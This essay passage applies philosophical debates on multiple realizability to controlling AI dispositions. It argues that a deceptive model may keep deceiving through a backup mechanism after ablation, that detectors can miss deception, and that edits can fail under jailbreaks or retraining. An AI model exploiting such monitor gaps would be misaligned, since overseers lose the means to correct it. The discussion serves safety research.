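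John Bickle used temperature to make a similar point about reduction. Three molecules with energies of 1, 2 and 3 have the same mean energy as three with energies of 2, 2 and 2. A real container of gas can stay at the same temperature while its molecules pass through indefinitely many arrangements. Temperature is the standard example of a successful reduction, yet it is multiply realized within a single system over time, which was supposed to be the kind of multiple realization most damaging to reductionism.

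Critics have attacked Bechtel and Mundale's evidence more than their diagnosis. Lawrence Shapiro, himself a critic of the multiple realizability argument, objected that they compared only homologous brain structures, which are corresponding structures in related species, and that a fair test would compare different brains with similar visual abilities. Ken Aizawa argued that brain mapping could succeed just as well if psychological states did have several realizers, so its success is not evidence against multiple realizability.

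Engineers who control a model by editing its mechanisms also cannot choose whichever grain is convenient. The harm determines how coarsely they must sort behavior. A psychologist might split "helping with a weapon" into several kinds of cognitive process, but a developer has to prevent all of them. The available edits determine how finely to sort mechanisms. For this purpose, two mechanisms are different if an edit that disables one leaves the other working. Researchers can examine such questions in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, but describing two independently working mechanisms in other terms does not make them one.

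### Corkscrews and eyes

Shapiro argued in 2000 that realizers are distinct in an interesting sense only if they differ in the properties that enable them to perform the function. Two corkscrews that differ only in color are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because color makes no difference to pulling corks. He said the same of a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one of the same design.

If two supposed realizers share most of their causally relevant properties, they are not really distinct, and there is no multiple realization. If they share few or none, then few laws will be true of both, and there is little reason to group them as one scientific kind. The remaining generalizations are ones Shapiro called "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

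Kim had similarly argued that each instance of a mental kind has exactly the causal powers of its realizer, so instances with different realizers belong to different kinds. Broad mental kinds would then be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a conclusion that McClamrock quotes and rejects in *Emergence Unscathed*. Colin Klein later added an example from materials science. Most discoveries about brittle steel do not apply to brittle glass, so "brittle" is a poor category for generalizing from one brittle material to another.

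Mark Couch held that a defender of multiple realization has to show both that the physical states differ in type and that their functions are the same. He thought the octopus eye failed the second test because its function is only similar to that of the mammal eye. Putnam had been impressed by how closely the two resemble each other, but Couch listed differences between octopus and primate eyes in their visual pigments, retinas and ways of focusing light, which make them respond to different stimuli and at different speeds.

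Carl Gillett replied that Shapiro had assumed the wrong account of realization. On a "flat" account, the realized property and the properties that realize it belong to the same object, as a corkscrew's function and shape both belong to the corkscrew. On a "dimensioned" account, the realized property belongs to a whole and the properties that realize it belong to its parts. Gillett argued that mechanistic explanations in science use the dimensioned account, that Fodor had this account in mind, and that Shapiro's dilemma fails against it.

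Aizawa developed a version of this reply that applies well to networks. He described multiple realization by compensatory differences, in which a change in one part offsets a change in another and the whole keeps exactly the same property. Suppose two attention heads add 3 and 1 to the residual stream along some direction on one prompt, and 2 and 2 on another. The total is 4 both times, so later layers that depend only on the total will behave identically. This meets Shapiro's demand for a precisely shared function, although the parts differ.

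The difference between the parts shows up when someone edits one of them. If the model refuses only when the total is at least 2, removing the first head leaves a total of 1 on the first prompt, and the model complies. On the second prompt, removing it leaves 2, and the model still refuses. Lowering the total itself below 2 would have made the model comply on both prompts. So whether these count as one realizer or two depends on what the engineer can edit.

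As advice to engineers, the two halves of Shapiro's dilemma differ greatly in value. If the mechanisms share the properties that matter, perhaps because they all write to one direction, a single edit may affect them all. If they share nothing, Shapiro can dismiss as dull the only generalization about them, which is that each can make the model deceive its users. But developers care a great deal about that generalization, and a safety team has to control these mechanisms even if the kind they form is worthless to science.

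### Why sufficient conditions are not enough

Robert Richardson took issue with Fodor's account of reduction itself. Fodor had required two-way bridge laws. In 1979 Richardson pointed to passages in the work of Ernest Nagel, on whose theory of reduction Fodor was relying, that ask for less. A one-way conditional is enough:

P₁x → Sx

The conditional P₁x → Sx means that the physical condition P₁ is sufficient for S. It can be true alongside P₂x → Sx and any number of similar conditionals, so multiple realizability is no objection to it.

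Even within philosophy, the reply does not save the identity theory, since an identity between P₁ and S would require the conditional to hold in both directions. Many philosophers also think that a reduction without identities should not count as a reduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lawrence Sklar's example of the Wiedemann-Franz law, which links the thermal conductivity of metals to their electrical conductivity. A physicist can use it to derive laws about one from laws about the other, but nobody concludes that the theory of electrical conduction reduces to the theory of heat conduction. The correlation points instead to a microscopic theory of matter that explains both.

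A successful steering experiment supports only a one-way conditional of Richardson's kind, P₁x → Sx. This is enough for causing a behavior but not for preventing it, because the conditional allows S to occur without P₁. Ruling that out would require the converse, Sx → P₁x, which is false if S is multiply realizable.

Richardson's reply partly supports monitoring, since it can justify acting on an alarm but not assuming honesty when there is none. Suppose an internal state is sufficient for deception but not necessary. A perfect detector for that state would raise no false alarms, but the absence of an alarm would not be evidence of honesty unless the developers also knew how much of the model's deception involves that state. If the state were instead necessary but not sufficient, the detector would miss no deception but would sometimes flag honest answers.

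### What the success of neuroscience suggests

Kim and Bickle appealed to how neuroscientists work. Neuroscientists study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision, and brain scans of different people performing the same task show activity in common areas. If mental states had very different realizers across species or people, these methods should yield few useful results. Since they yield many, Kim and Bickle concluded that multiple realization must be less common than philosophers think.

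Kim and Bickle responded similarly to the evidence from brain damage. When another area takes over a lost function, it does so in a regular way, through mechanisms that evolution has preserved across species. The patient also usually performs worse than before, so it is debatable whether the new area realizes the same function or a similar but weaker one.

Bickle's most striking case is memory consolidation, the conversion of fragile short-term memories into lasting ones. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains, but experimenters have traced consolidation in all three to the same chain of molecular signals inside neurons, which ends in a protein called CREB. By altering a single protein in the chain, they have produced animals that cannot form long-term memories, though their short-term memory, senses, movement and motivation are intact. So a function that appears to have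 many realizers at the level of brain anatomy may have only one at the molecular level. Bickle expected more such cases, because evolution seldom changes the working parts of proteins that cells depend on.

This result is close to ideal for an engineer, because the protein is a shared component and removing it eliminates one capacity while leaving the others intact. But Aizawa disputed Bickle's interpretation, noting that the proteins themselves, and the DNA sequences that code for them, differ between species. Carrie Figdor challenged the wider appeal to neuroscience. Imaging studies often find different areas active in different people, and sometimes in the same person repeating the same task. Neuroscientists call this "degeneracy", a term borrowed from biology for cases in which structurally different elements perform the same function. Their use of the term suggests that their practice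 allows for such cases.

Bickle's evolutionary argument also has no obvious counterpart in AI. Flies and mice share machinery because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Language models trained separately have no common ancestor, although they may have similar architectures and training data. Models adapted from the same base model do inherit its weights. The argument's methodological point still applies to AI. Components that look like alternatives at one level of description may all depend on the same mechanism at a lower level, and researchers will not find it unless they look there.

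### Differently the same

Thomas Polger and Shapiro brought the debate together in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), which defends a modest identity theory. They do not deny that multiple realization occurs. They argue that it is much rarer than its supporters need, because not every variation in mechanism counts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, their test comes to four conditions on a pair of systems:

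1. The science that studies the function classifies them as the same.
2. The science that studies the mechanisms classifies them as different.
3. The differences in mechanism are among the things that make both systems perform the shared function. The systems must be "differently the same".
4. Those differences do not merely correspond to individual differences in how the two systems perform the function.

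Single-lens eyes, which work like a camera, and the compound eyes of insects meet all the conditions. Corkscrews of different colors fail the third, and many other cases that philosophers had taken for granted fail at least one. An apparent second realizer for vision comes from a famous experiment in which researchers rerouted the connections from the eyes of developing ferrets, so that visual signals reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but they did worse than normal ferrets on visual tests, so Polger and Shapiro concluded that the difference in wiring had produced a difference in function.

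Endicott complained that Polger and Shapiro's book, as a defense of mind-brain identities, should have given more examples of them. Umut Baysan thought that Polger and Shapiro had changed the terms of the debate by asking their opponents to show that all psychological kinds are functional or realized kinds, while needing only some mind-brain identities for their own view. He also wanted more discussion of merely possible realizers. Polger and Shapiro answered that claims about possibility need evidence too, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases. Couch and Danny Booth worried about the book's heavy reliance on how scientists happen to classify things.

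Mazviita Chirimuuta raised the objection that matters most for AI. In biology, robustness is a living system's ability to maintain a function when its lower-level mechanisms change. Chirimuuta noted that the fourth condition would probably exclude many cases of robustness, as it excluded the ferrets, and suspected that a definition with this result was missing something about how living systems work.

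Polger and Shapiro argue that strict multiple realization is rare. This is a serious reply to Putnam, whose argument requires the very same mental state in different creatures. It is much less reassuring to developers, because a weaker substitute for a dangerous mechanism can also be dangerous. Suppose researchers ablate a model's main mechanism for deception, and another takes over that succeeds 60 percent as often. By Polger and Shapiro's standard this might not be multiple realization, since the two mechanisms perform differently, but the model would still be deceiving people.

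### Readable neurons

The closest thing to the reductionist position in AI today is the belief that researchers will soon be able to read a model's internal mechanisms and fix what is wrong with them. Its best-known statement is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of revealing tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan it again to see how well the treatment was working. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years.

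Amodei could cite some early successes. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic had also amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that activating one sufficient mechanism can produce a behavior, but preventing a behavior is harder. Amodei suggested that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", which would require knowing every internal mechanism by which a jailbreak can succeed. The second scan is a sensible precaution, but it will find a remaining mechanism only if the scanner can recognize it.

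At that time Amodei thought that most neurons in a model's multilayer perceptrons were "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated concepts. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the combinations into features. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

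Newer work suggests that the neurons were more orderly than they looked. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles", separately. By this count, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures make sense given how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

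*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on another Qwen model. It is a companion study from the same company, and Cammarata is one of its authors. On each pass through the model, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, but the researchers explicitly reject the idea that every neuron means one thing.

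These results are encouraging for anyone looking for mechanisms, but they do not imply that each disposition has a single realizer. Even if each neuron has only one job, many neurons, or groups of neurons, could be able to do the same job, just as every employee in a hospital can have a clear job title while forty of them are nurses.

Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron that covers many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. All of these neurons are easy to interpret. To stop the network from recognizing cars, someone would have to remove one neuron in the small version but many in the large one. Growth can therefore make a network easier to interpret while spreading a broad function across more neurons.

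The tests of individual neurons also leave the question open. Tigges and colleagues ablated neurons and then used the written descriptions to simulate the missing activity, which repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This is a demanding check of a description's accuracy, but removing a neuron with a perfect backup would cause no damage to repair, so the check would not work in the case that matters most for multiple realizability. Removing weak activations is no better as a test for rare dispositions, because an average over ordinary text would hardly differ whether the model lost or kept a mechanism that operates on one prompt in a million.

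Readability makes the problem more manageable. The pessimistic argument is strongest when nobody can tell whether a list of realizers is complete, and a searchable catalog of neurons would help to complete it. An engineer could look up every neuron whose description mentions refusing, remove them all, and see what the model does. But with 2 percent of poles unexplained, a network with a million neurons would still have 40,000 unexplained poles. The catalog would also have to describe combinations of neurons as well as single ones. In Soares's story the AI gets around its reviewers by searching an abstract graph, and every neuron involved in that search could have an accurate, harmless-sounding description.

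## The view that control needs reliable interventions, not identities

A third position on mechanism-level control holds that a disposition can have many realizers and still be controllable, provided that some intervention changes it reliably over the conditions that matter. For example, nobody needs to know how the molecules of a gas are moving to cool it, because a refrigerator works on all the arrangements that can realize a given temperature. Similarly, someone who has found a reliable intervention on a disposition need not identify the disposition with a mechanism, as reductionists wanted to. The existence of many possible realizers is an objection only if the intervention fails on some of them.

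### Causes as ways of changing things

The philosophical basis for this view comes mostly from James Woodward, who analyzes causes in terms of interventions. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, starts from the minimal condition that X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changes X in B would also change Y. An intervention is an unconfounded manipulation, roughly one that affects Y only through X. The condition does not depend on what X is made of, so an intention or a direction in activation space can be a cause if changing it changes behavior.

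A single intervention that works is enough to meet this condition. Causal claims that meet it can still differ in stability, the extent to which the relationship holds when background conditions change. If ablating a direction stops refusals in short English conversations but not in long ones or in Korean, the direction is an unstable cause of refusal.

Causal claims can also differ in proportionality. The standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets, of any shade. When it pecks at a scarlet target, the target's being scarlet meets the minimal condition, because changing the color to blue would have stopped the pecking. But the claim that scarlet causes pecking leaves out that the pigeon also pecks at other shades of red, such as maroon. The claim that red causes pecking covers the whole pattern. Woodward holds that, other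 things being equal, we should prefer causal claims that more fully represent what the effect depends on. He considers the claim about scarlet incomplete rather than false.

An engineer who has ablated one of several realizers is like someone who has thrown away the scarlet targets and left the maroon ones.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn the idea into a two-part test. F makes a difference to G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present whenever F is present and G is absent whenever F is absent. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second part, because patients who take 200 mg recover too. "More than 50 mg" fails the first, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill. "At least 150 mg" passes both.

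Steering experiments roughly test the first part, and ablation experiments roughly test the second. A single realizer, like the exact dose, can pass the first test and fail the second. An engineer needs the counterpart of "at least 150 mg", a variable that has the same value for every realizer and that someone can change.

### Intentions and firing patterns

Woodward introduced an example of how a state with many realizers could be such a variable. Richard Andersen's laboratory at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate, so many neural patterns can realize one intention.

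Suppose a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit, and on this occasion the firing pattern N₁₁ realizes its intention. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion principle implies that N₁₁ caused the movement and the intention did not. List and Menzies disagree, because the monkey would have reached for the same fruit if a different pattern had realized the same intention. N₁₁ therefore fails the second part of their test, while the intention passes both. They call causal relations like the one between the intention and the movement realization-insensitive. Woodward had developed a similar notion, realization-independent dependency, in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008).

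Whether a relation is realization-insensitive depends on the system, and there is no general argument that it always will be. If only some of the firing patterns that realize the intention led to reaching, we could not predict the movement from the intention alone, or reliably produce it by giving the monkey that intention.

Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that an intervention on a higher-level variable, such as an intention, also changes its realizer, such as the activity of neurons, and that we should reject the demand to hold the realizer fixed. If we held it fixed, the intention could not change, and no higher-level state would ever count as a cause. Changing whether a language model represents a request as harmful likewise means changing some numbers inside the model. Control depends on whether every setting of those numbers that produces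 the new representation has the same effect on what the model does.

### When there is no shared variable

One could try to get a shared variable simply by defining one. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall raised this possibility as an objection to proportionality. If tickling the pigeon's chin or stimulating its cerebellum also makes it peck, then a variable that is "true" whenever the pigeon sees red, is tickled or receives the stimulation covers more of what pecking depends on than redness does. Yet it seems a worse explanation.

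Woodward answers that these are three variables, because an experimenter can change each independently of the others, and the pathways from them to pecking can break down separately. A blindfold stops the pigeon from pecking at red targets but doesn't change how it responds to tickling. Treating the three causes as one variable would hide this difference.

On the third position, then, a single intervention may not be enough to control every disposition. If a model's refusal mechanisms have something in common, as shades of red do, one intervention on that common feature will affect them all. If they are as different as a red target and a tickle, the engineer has to find and block each pathway, as the pessimists said. Grouping such mechanisms under the description "whatever makes the model refuse" does not provide a way to change them.

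Another of Franklin-Hall's examples could serve as a warning about how researchers find directions. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, predicts a pigeon's pecking perfectly as long as the pigeon sees no other color. Likewise, a direction computed from requests for bomb recipes and requests for cake recipes may separate those two groups perfectly but do poorly at identifying requests for malware.

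### How much detail can drop out

Higher-level control is possible because of a relation Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Lower-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if they can affect it but stop mattering once the value of a higher-level variable is fixed. For example, changing a target from scarlet to blue affects the pigeon, but changing it from scarlet to maroon does not, because the target is still red.

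Multiple realizability is a much weaker condition than conditional irrelevance. It requires only that some different lower-level states realize the same higher-level state, whereas conditional irrelevance requires that none of the remaining variation affect the outcome. For example, two internal states could both count as representing a request as harmful, yet one could lead to a refusal and the other to a partial answer. Showing that a disposition has many realizers therefore doesn't establish whether it can be controlled, unless we also know whether the differences between them affect what the model does.

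Complete irrelevance may be uncommon, and Woodward allows for weaker versions in which a few exceptional details still matter. Almost every microscopic state of a gas with a given temperature, pressure and volume leads to the same large-scale behavior, and physicists can ignore the exceptions. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that without this insensitivity to detail, someone modeling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks.

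On the engineer's behalf, one might doubt that "almost every" carries over to safety so easily, because nobody is trying to steer a gas into its exceptional states, whereas people who write jailbreaks search for inputs on which a model's usual behavior breaks down. An exception that would almost never come up by chance can come up every day once somebody finds it and posts it online.

### What one realization can teach

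In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that multiple realizability does not make it pointless to study particular mechanisms. They trace the impression that it does to a confusion between two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has ontological autonomy if its kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state, and methodological autonomy if psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realizability supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible premises, but deny that it supports methodological autonomy.

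Their example is chess. People can play it on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pieces. But shape can help an observer who has to work out the rules by watching. On an ordinary board, the front-row pieces all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move in the same way. A set of coconuts might offer no such clue, but the clue on the board is still useful.

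Researchers studying a language model are in the same position as the observer in the chess example, since nobody wrote down the rules the model follows. What they learn about one model's refusal mechanism can help them decide what to look for in other models, even if those work differently. But the chess example is about discovering how something works, and a good clue to a function may be useless for changing it. The observer can tell from a pawn's shape how it moves, but filing the pawn into another shape would not change the rules.

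### One variable, several states

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether a higher-level variable can be used to control a network. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed system if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on that system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match. They match if both contain two objects that are the same or both contain two that differ.

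The simple model first sets B₁ to 1 if the first two objects are the same and to 0 if they differ. It then sets B₂ in the same way for the second pair, and outputs "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

Now take a small network that does the task, here a slightly simplified version of theirs. Each object is a 0 or a 1, and the first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

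Later layers use only the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and the network answers "yes" if the sums are equal. No single unit corresponds to B₁, but the pair (h₁, h₂) does. The pair is (0, 0) if the first two objects are the same, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if they differ, depending on which object is the 1. So "different" has two realizers in this network.

The table compares two interventions on inputs whose first pair differs and whose second pair is the same.

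| Input | (h₁, h₂) | Normal answer | After setting h₁ to 0 | After setting both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | (1, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | (0, 1) | no | no | yes |

Ablating h₁ changes the answer only when "different" takes the form (1, 0). A researcher would therefore think h₁ controlled the network's judgment or was irrelevant to it, depending on whether they tested inputs like the first or the second. Setting the pair to (0, 0) intervenes on B₁ itself and works for both realizers. The simple model predicts this, because changing B₁ from 0 to 1 makes it equal to B₂.

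In general, let L be the network and H the simple model. A map τ translates the network's states into those of the simple model, and a second map ω translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

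Trained networks are seldom this tidy. In a network that had learned the same task, researchers found no group of neurons that corresponded to B₁, but they found the variable after rotating the layer's activation space, which replaces the axes for single neurons with directions that combine several neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow redescribing the network's variables before the comparison.

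### When the map does the work

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any redescription they like, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof needs a few assumptions, chiefly that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that each layer can lead to any output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. They argue these are reasonable for language models.

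Their experiments also used networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. The researchers trained a map to find this variable in the model, then replaced its value with the value from another sentence and checked whether the model's output changed as the algorithm predicted. When the map was a flexible neural network, the predictions were right 100 percent of the time in language models with random weights. An untrained model has no mechanism for the task, so the map must have supplied it.

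Linear maps, such as rotations, came close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability at the task. This suggests allowing only linear maps, but even those sometimes did better than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the preference. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

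Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 had already argued that, on a loose enough definition of computation, ordinary physical objects carry out computations that nobody would attribute to them. Geiger and colleagues accept that the new theorem is a stronger result of the same kind, and they give two replies.

They first suggest that the theorem could be good news, because its proof shows how to manipulate a network in terms of familiar concepts. If we care only about one precisely defined behavior, it is hard to see what more we could ask of an explanation. This should not reassure a developer, because a map that produces correct answers from random weights is close to a device that overwrites the model's answers. Such a device could be useful, but we would learn little from its success about the model's own dispositions, or about what the model would do on inputs that were not used to build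 the map.

Their other reply, that we usually want an explanation to predict new cases, is more helpful. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by using B₁ and B₂, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows as well. An artificial map gives us no reason to expect this, but a map that follows how the system works may. Consistent with this, Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

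So a good score on the inputs used to find a variable is weak evidence that changing the variable reliably controls the model, and the score on a different kind of input is much stronger evidence.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Some interpretability researchers use a version of this position to choose what to work on. In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic interpretability", which aims at safety interventions and measures them on proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for the real goal), from "ambitious interpretability", which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward pragmatic work.

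The pragmatic approach makes sense because understanding a mechanism and controlling it can be separate problems. Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. But judging interventions by results helps only if researchers measure the right results. A team could keep improving its score on a proxy for deception without reducing the deception that matters. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding and failure in deployment among its risks.

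### Four tests for an intervention

If reliable intervention is the standard, a claim to control a disposition has to survive tests of its range, specificity, side effects and durability.

Range is the set of contexts in which the intervention works, and averages can hide gaps in it. A success rate of 95 percent might mean 95 percent in every context, or 100 percent in nineteen contexts and zero in the twentieth. We would expect the second pattern if another realizer produced the behavior in the twentieth context, and an attacker who discovered that context could use it every time. Testing more prompts of the same kind will not reveal the gap. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, a developer can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but only for prompts drawn from the same source.

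An intervention is specific if it changes the intended disposition and leaves related ones unchanged. Making a model refuse every request would stop it from helping with weapons, but it would do so by controlling whether the model answers at all. An edit meant to prevent deception should leave the model able to recognize a scam or write a villain's dialogue. Developers can check this with pairs of very similar prompts, in only one of which the disposition should operate.

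Side effects are changes to abilities with no obvious connection to the disposition, such as arithmetic or translation. They matter most when the best place to intervene is a shared component, because useful abilities may depend on it too, as in Soares's story. Testers have to look for side effects where they have no particular reason to expect them, so a broad set of ordinary tasks is more useful here than a few carefully chosen ones.

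An intervention is durable if its effect lasts when the model changes. It can pass the other tests on the current weights and still fail after the next round of training. Geiger and colleagues note that explaining a system's behavior across such changes generally requires accounting for how it learns, which a map of its present mechanisms leaves out. Developers can test durability directly by training the edited model on new data, including data chosen to bring the old behavior back. If they release the weights, anyone can run that training, so the edit has to survive it.

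## Whether networks that do the same thing do it the same way

An edit is more likely to pass those tests if the disposition has a single realizer, so it matters how often multiple realization happens. In one well-studied case, a small group of neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part sequence of bursts that drives the stomach muscles. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and connection strengths. More than 400,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals, and some had almost identical rhythms even though their connection strengths were very different.

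A simulation can only show that such realizers are possible. But in 2006 David Schulz and colleagues measured real crab neurons and found that the same electrical property of the same cell could differ two- to fourfold between animals.

Circuits that behave alike can also respond differently to the same disturbance. In 2012, Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the circuits of individual crabs. Up to about 23°C, the cells of every animal kept nearly the same relative timing, but at higher temperatures the rhythm broke down in ways that differed between animals. Leandro Alonso and Marder (2020) simulated circuits that kept their rhythm across a range of temperatures, then deleted one electrical current at a time. Deleting the same current could have different effects on the same circuit when it was cold and when it was warm. This is a worrying precedent for ablating parts of a language model,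 because the circuit had behaved normally at both temperatures before the deletion.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have looked for the same phenomenon in artificial networks trained on tasks simple enough to reverse-engineer. A common one is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms that both reached perfect accuracy.

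Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and has coordinates (0.5, −0.866), while 3 is at 90° and has coordinates (0, 1).

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. The network has only the coordinates, so it multiplies them according to the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
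sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer by how close its position is to this point, and 1 scores highest.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (0.25, 0.067). This midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the angle of the right answer. Other pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the center, though sometimes on the far side. The midpoint of 8 and 5, for example, is at 195°. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the disc, and doubling the angle gives 30° for both slices, since 390° is a full turn plus 30°. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values:

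horizontal: |0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183
vertical: (|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|) / √2 = 0.095

The result is at about 27°, and the nearest number is again 1.

A transformer's attention can do the multiplication that the clock needs. The pizza needs only absolute values, which a network's ordinary layers compute easily, but it has a weakness. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers, the scores for a candidate answer c are

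clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm's score shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the center, so the algorithm cannot distinguish their sums.

Networks get around this by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 percent. The circles work in parallel, but no single one is enough for accurate addition, so they are better described as parts of one realizer than as several realizers.

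Zhong and colleagues could largely determine which algorithm a network learned by adjusting how much it could use attention. Networks usually learned the pizza algorithm below a certain threshold and the clock algorithm above it, though some seemed to combine the two. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent among those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study.

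### One algorithm after all?

Reductionists who suspect that philosophers distinguish mechanisms too finely would ask whether the clock and pizza algorithms are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

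That theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. McCracken and colleagues found that the networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron's input rises and falls like a wave as one counts through the numbers, so the neuron is active for only some of them. Neurons that share a frequency narrow down the answer, and a few frequencies together identify it. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This description fitted clock-type transformers, pizza-type transformers and plain networks without attention.

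Researchers had earlier reported different algorithms for other kinds of arithmetic too. According to McCracken and colleagues, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues generalized the clock into a single algorithm for combining the elements of any mathematical group, including the ways of reordering a list. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different algorithm, which sorts the elements into equal-sized classes called cosets. McCracken and colleagues think their own account covers this algorithm too, because the sets of numbers that activate their neurons are a looser kind of coset. They have not tested groups between the two extremes of modular addition and reordering.

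McCracken and colleagues describe clocks and pizzas as "different realizations of one algorithmic template". This is compatible with Putnam's view, since the same high-level algorithm can be realized in multiple ways at a lower level.

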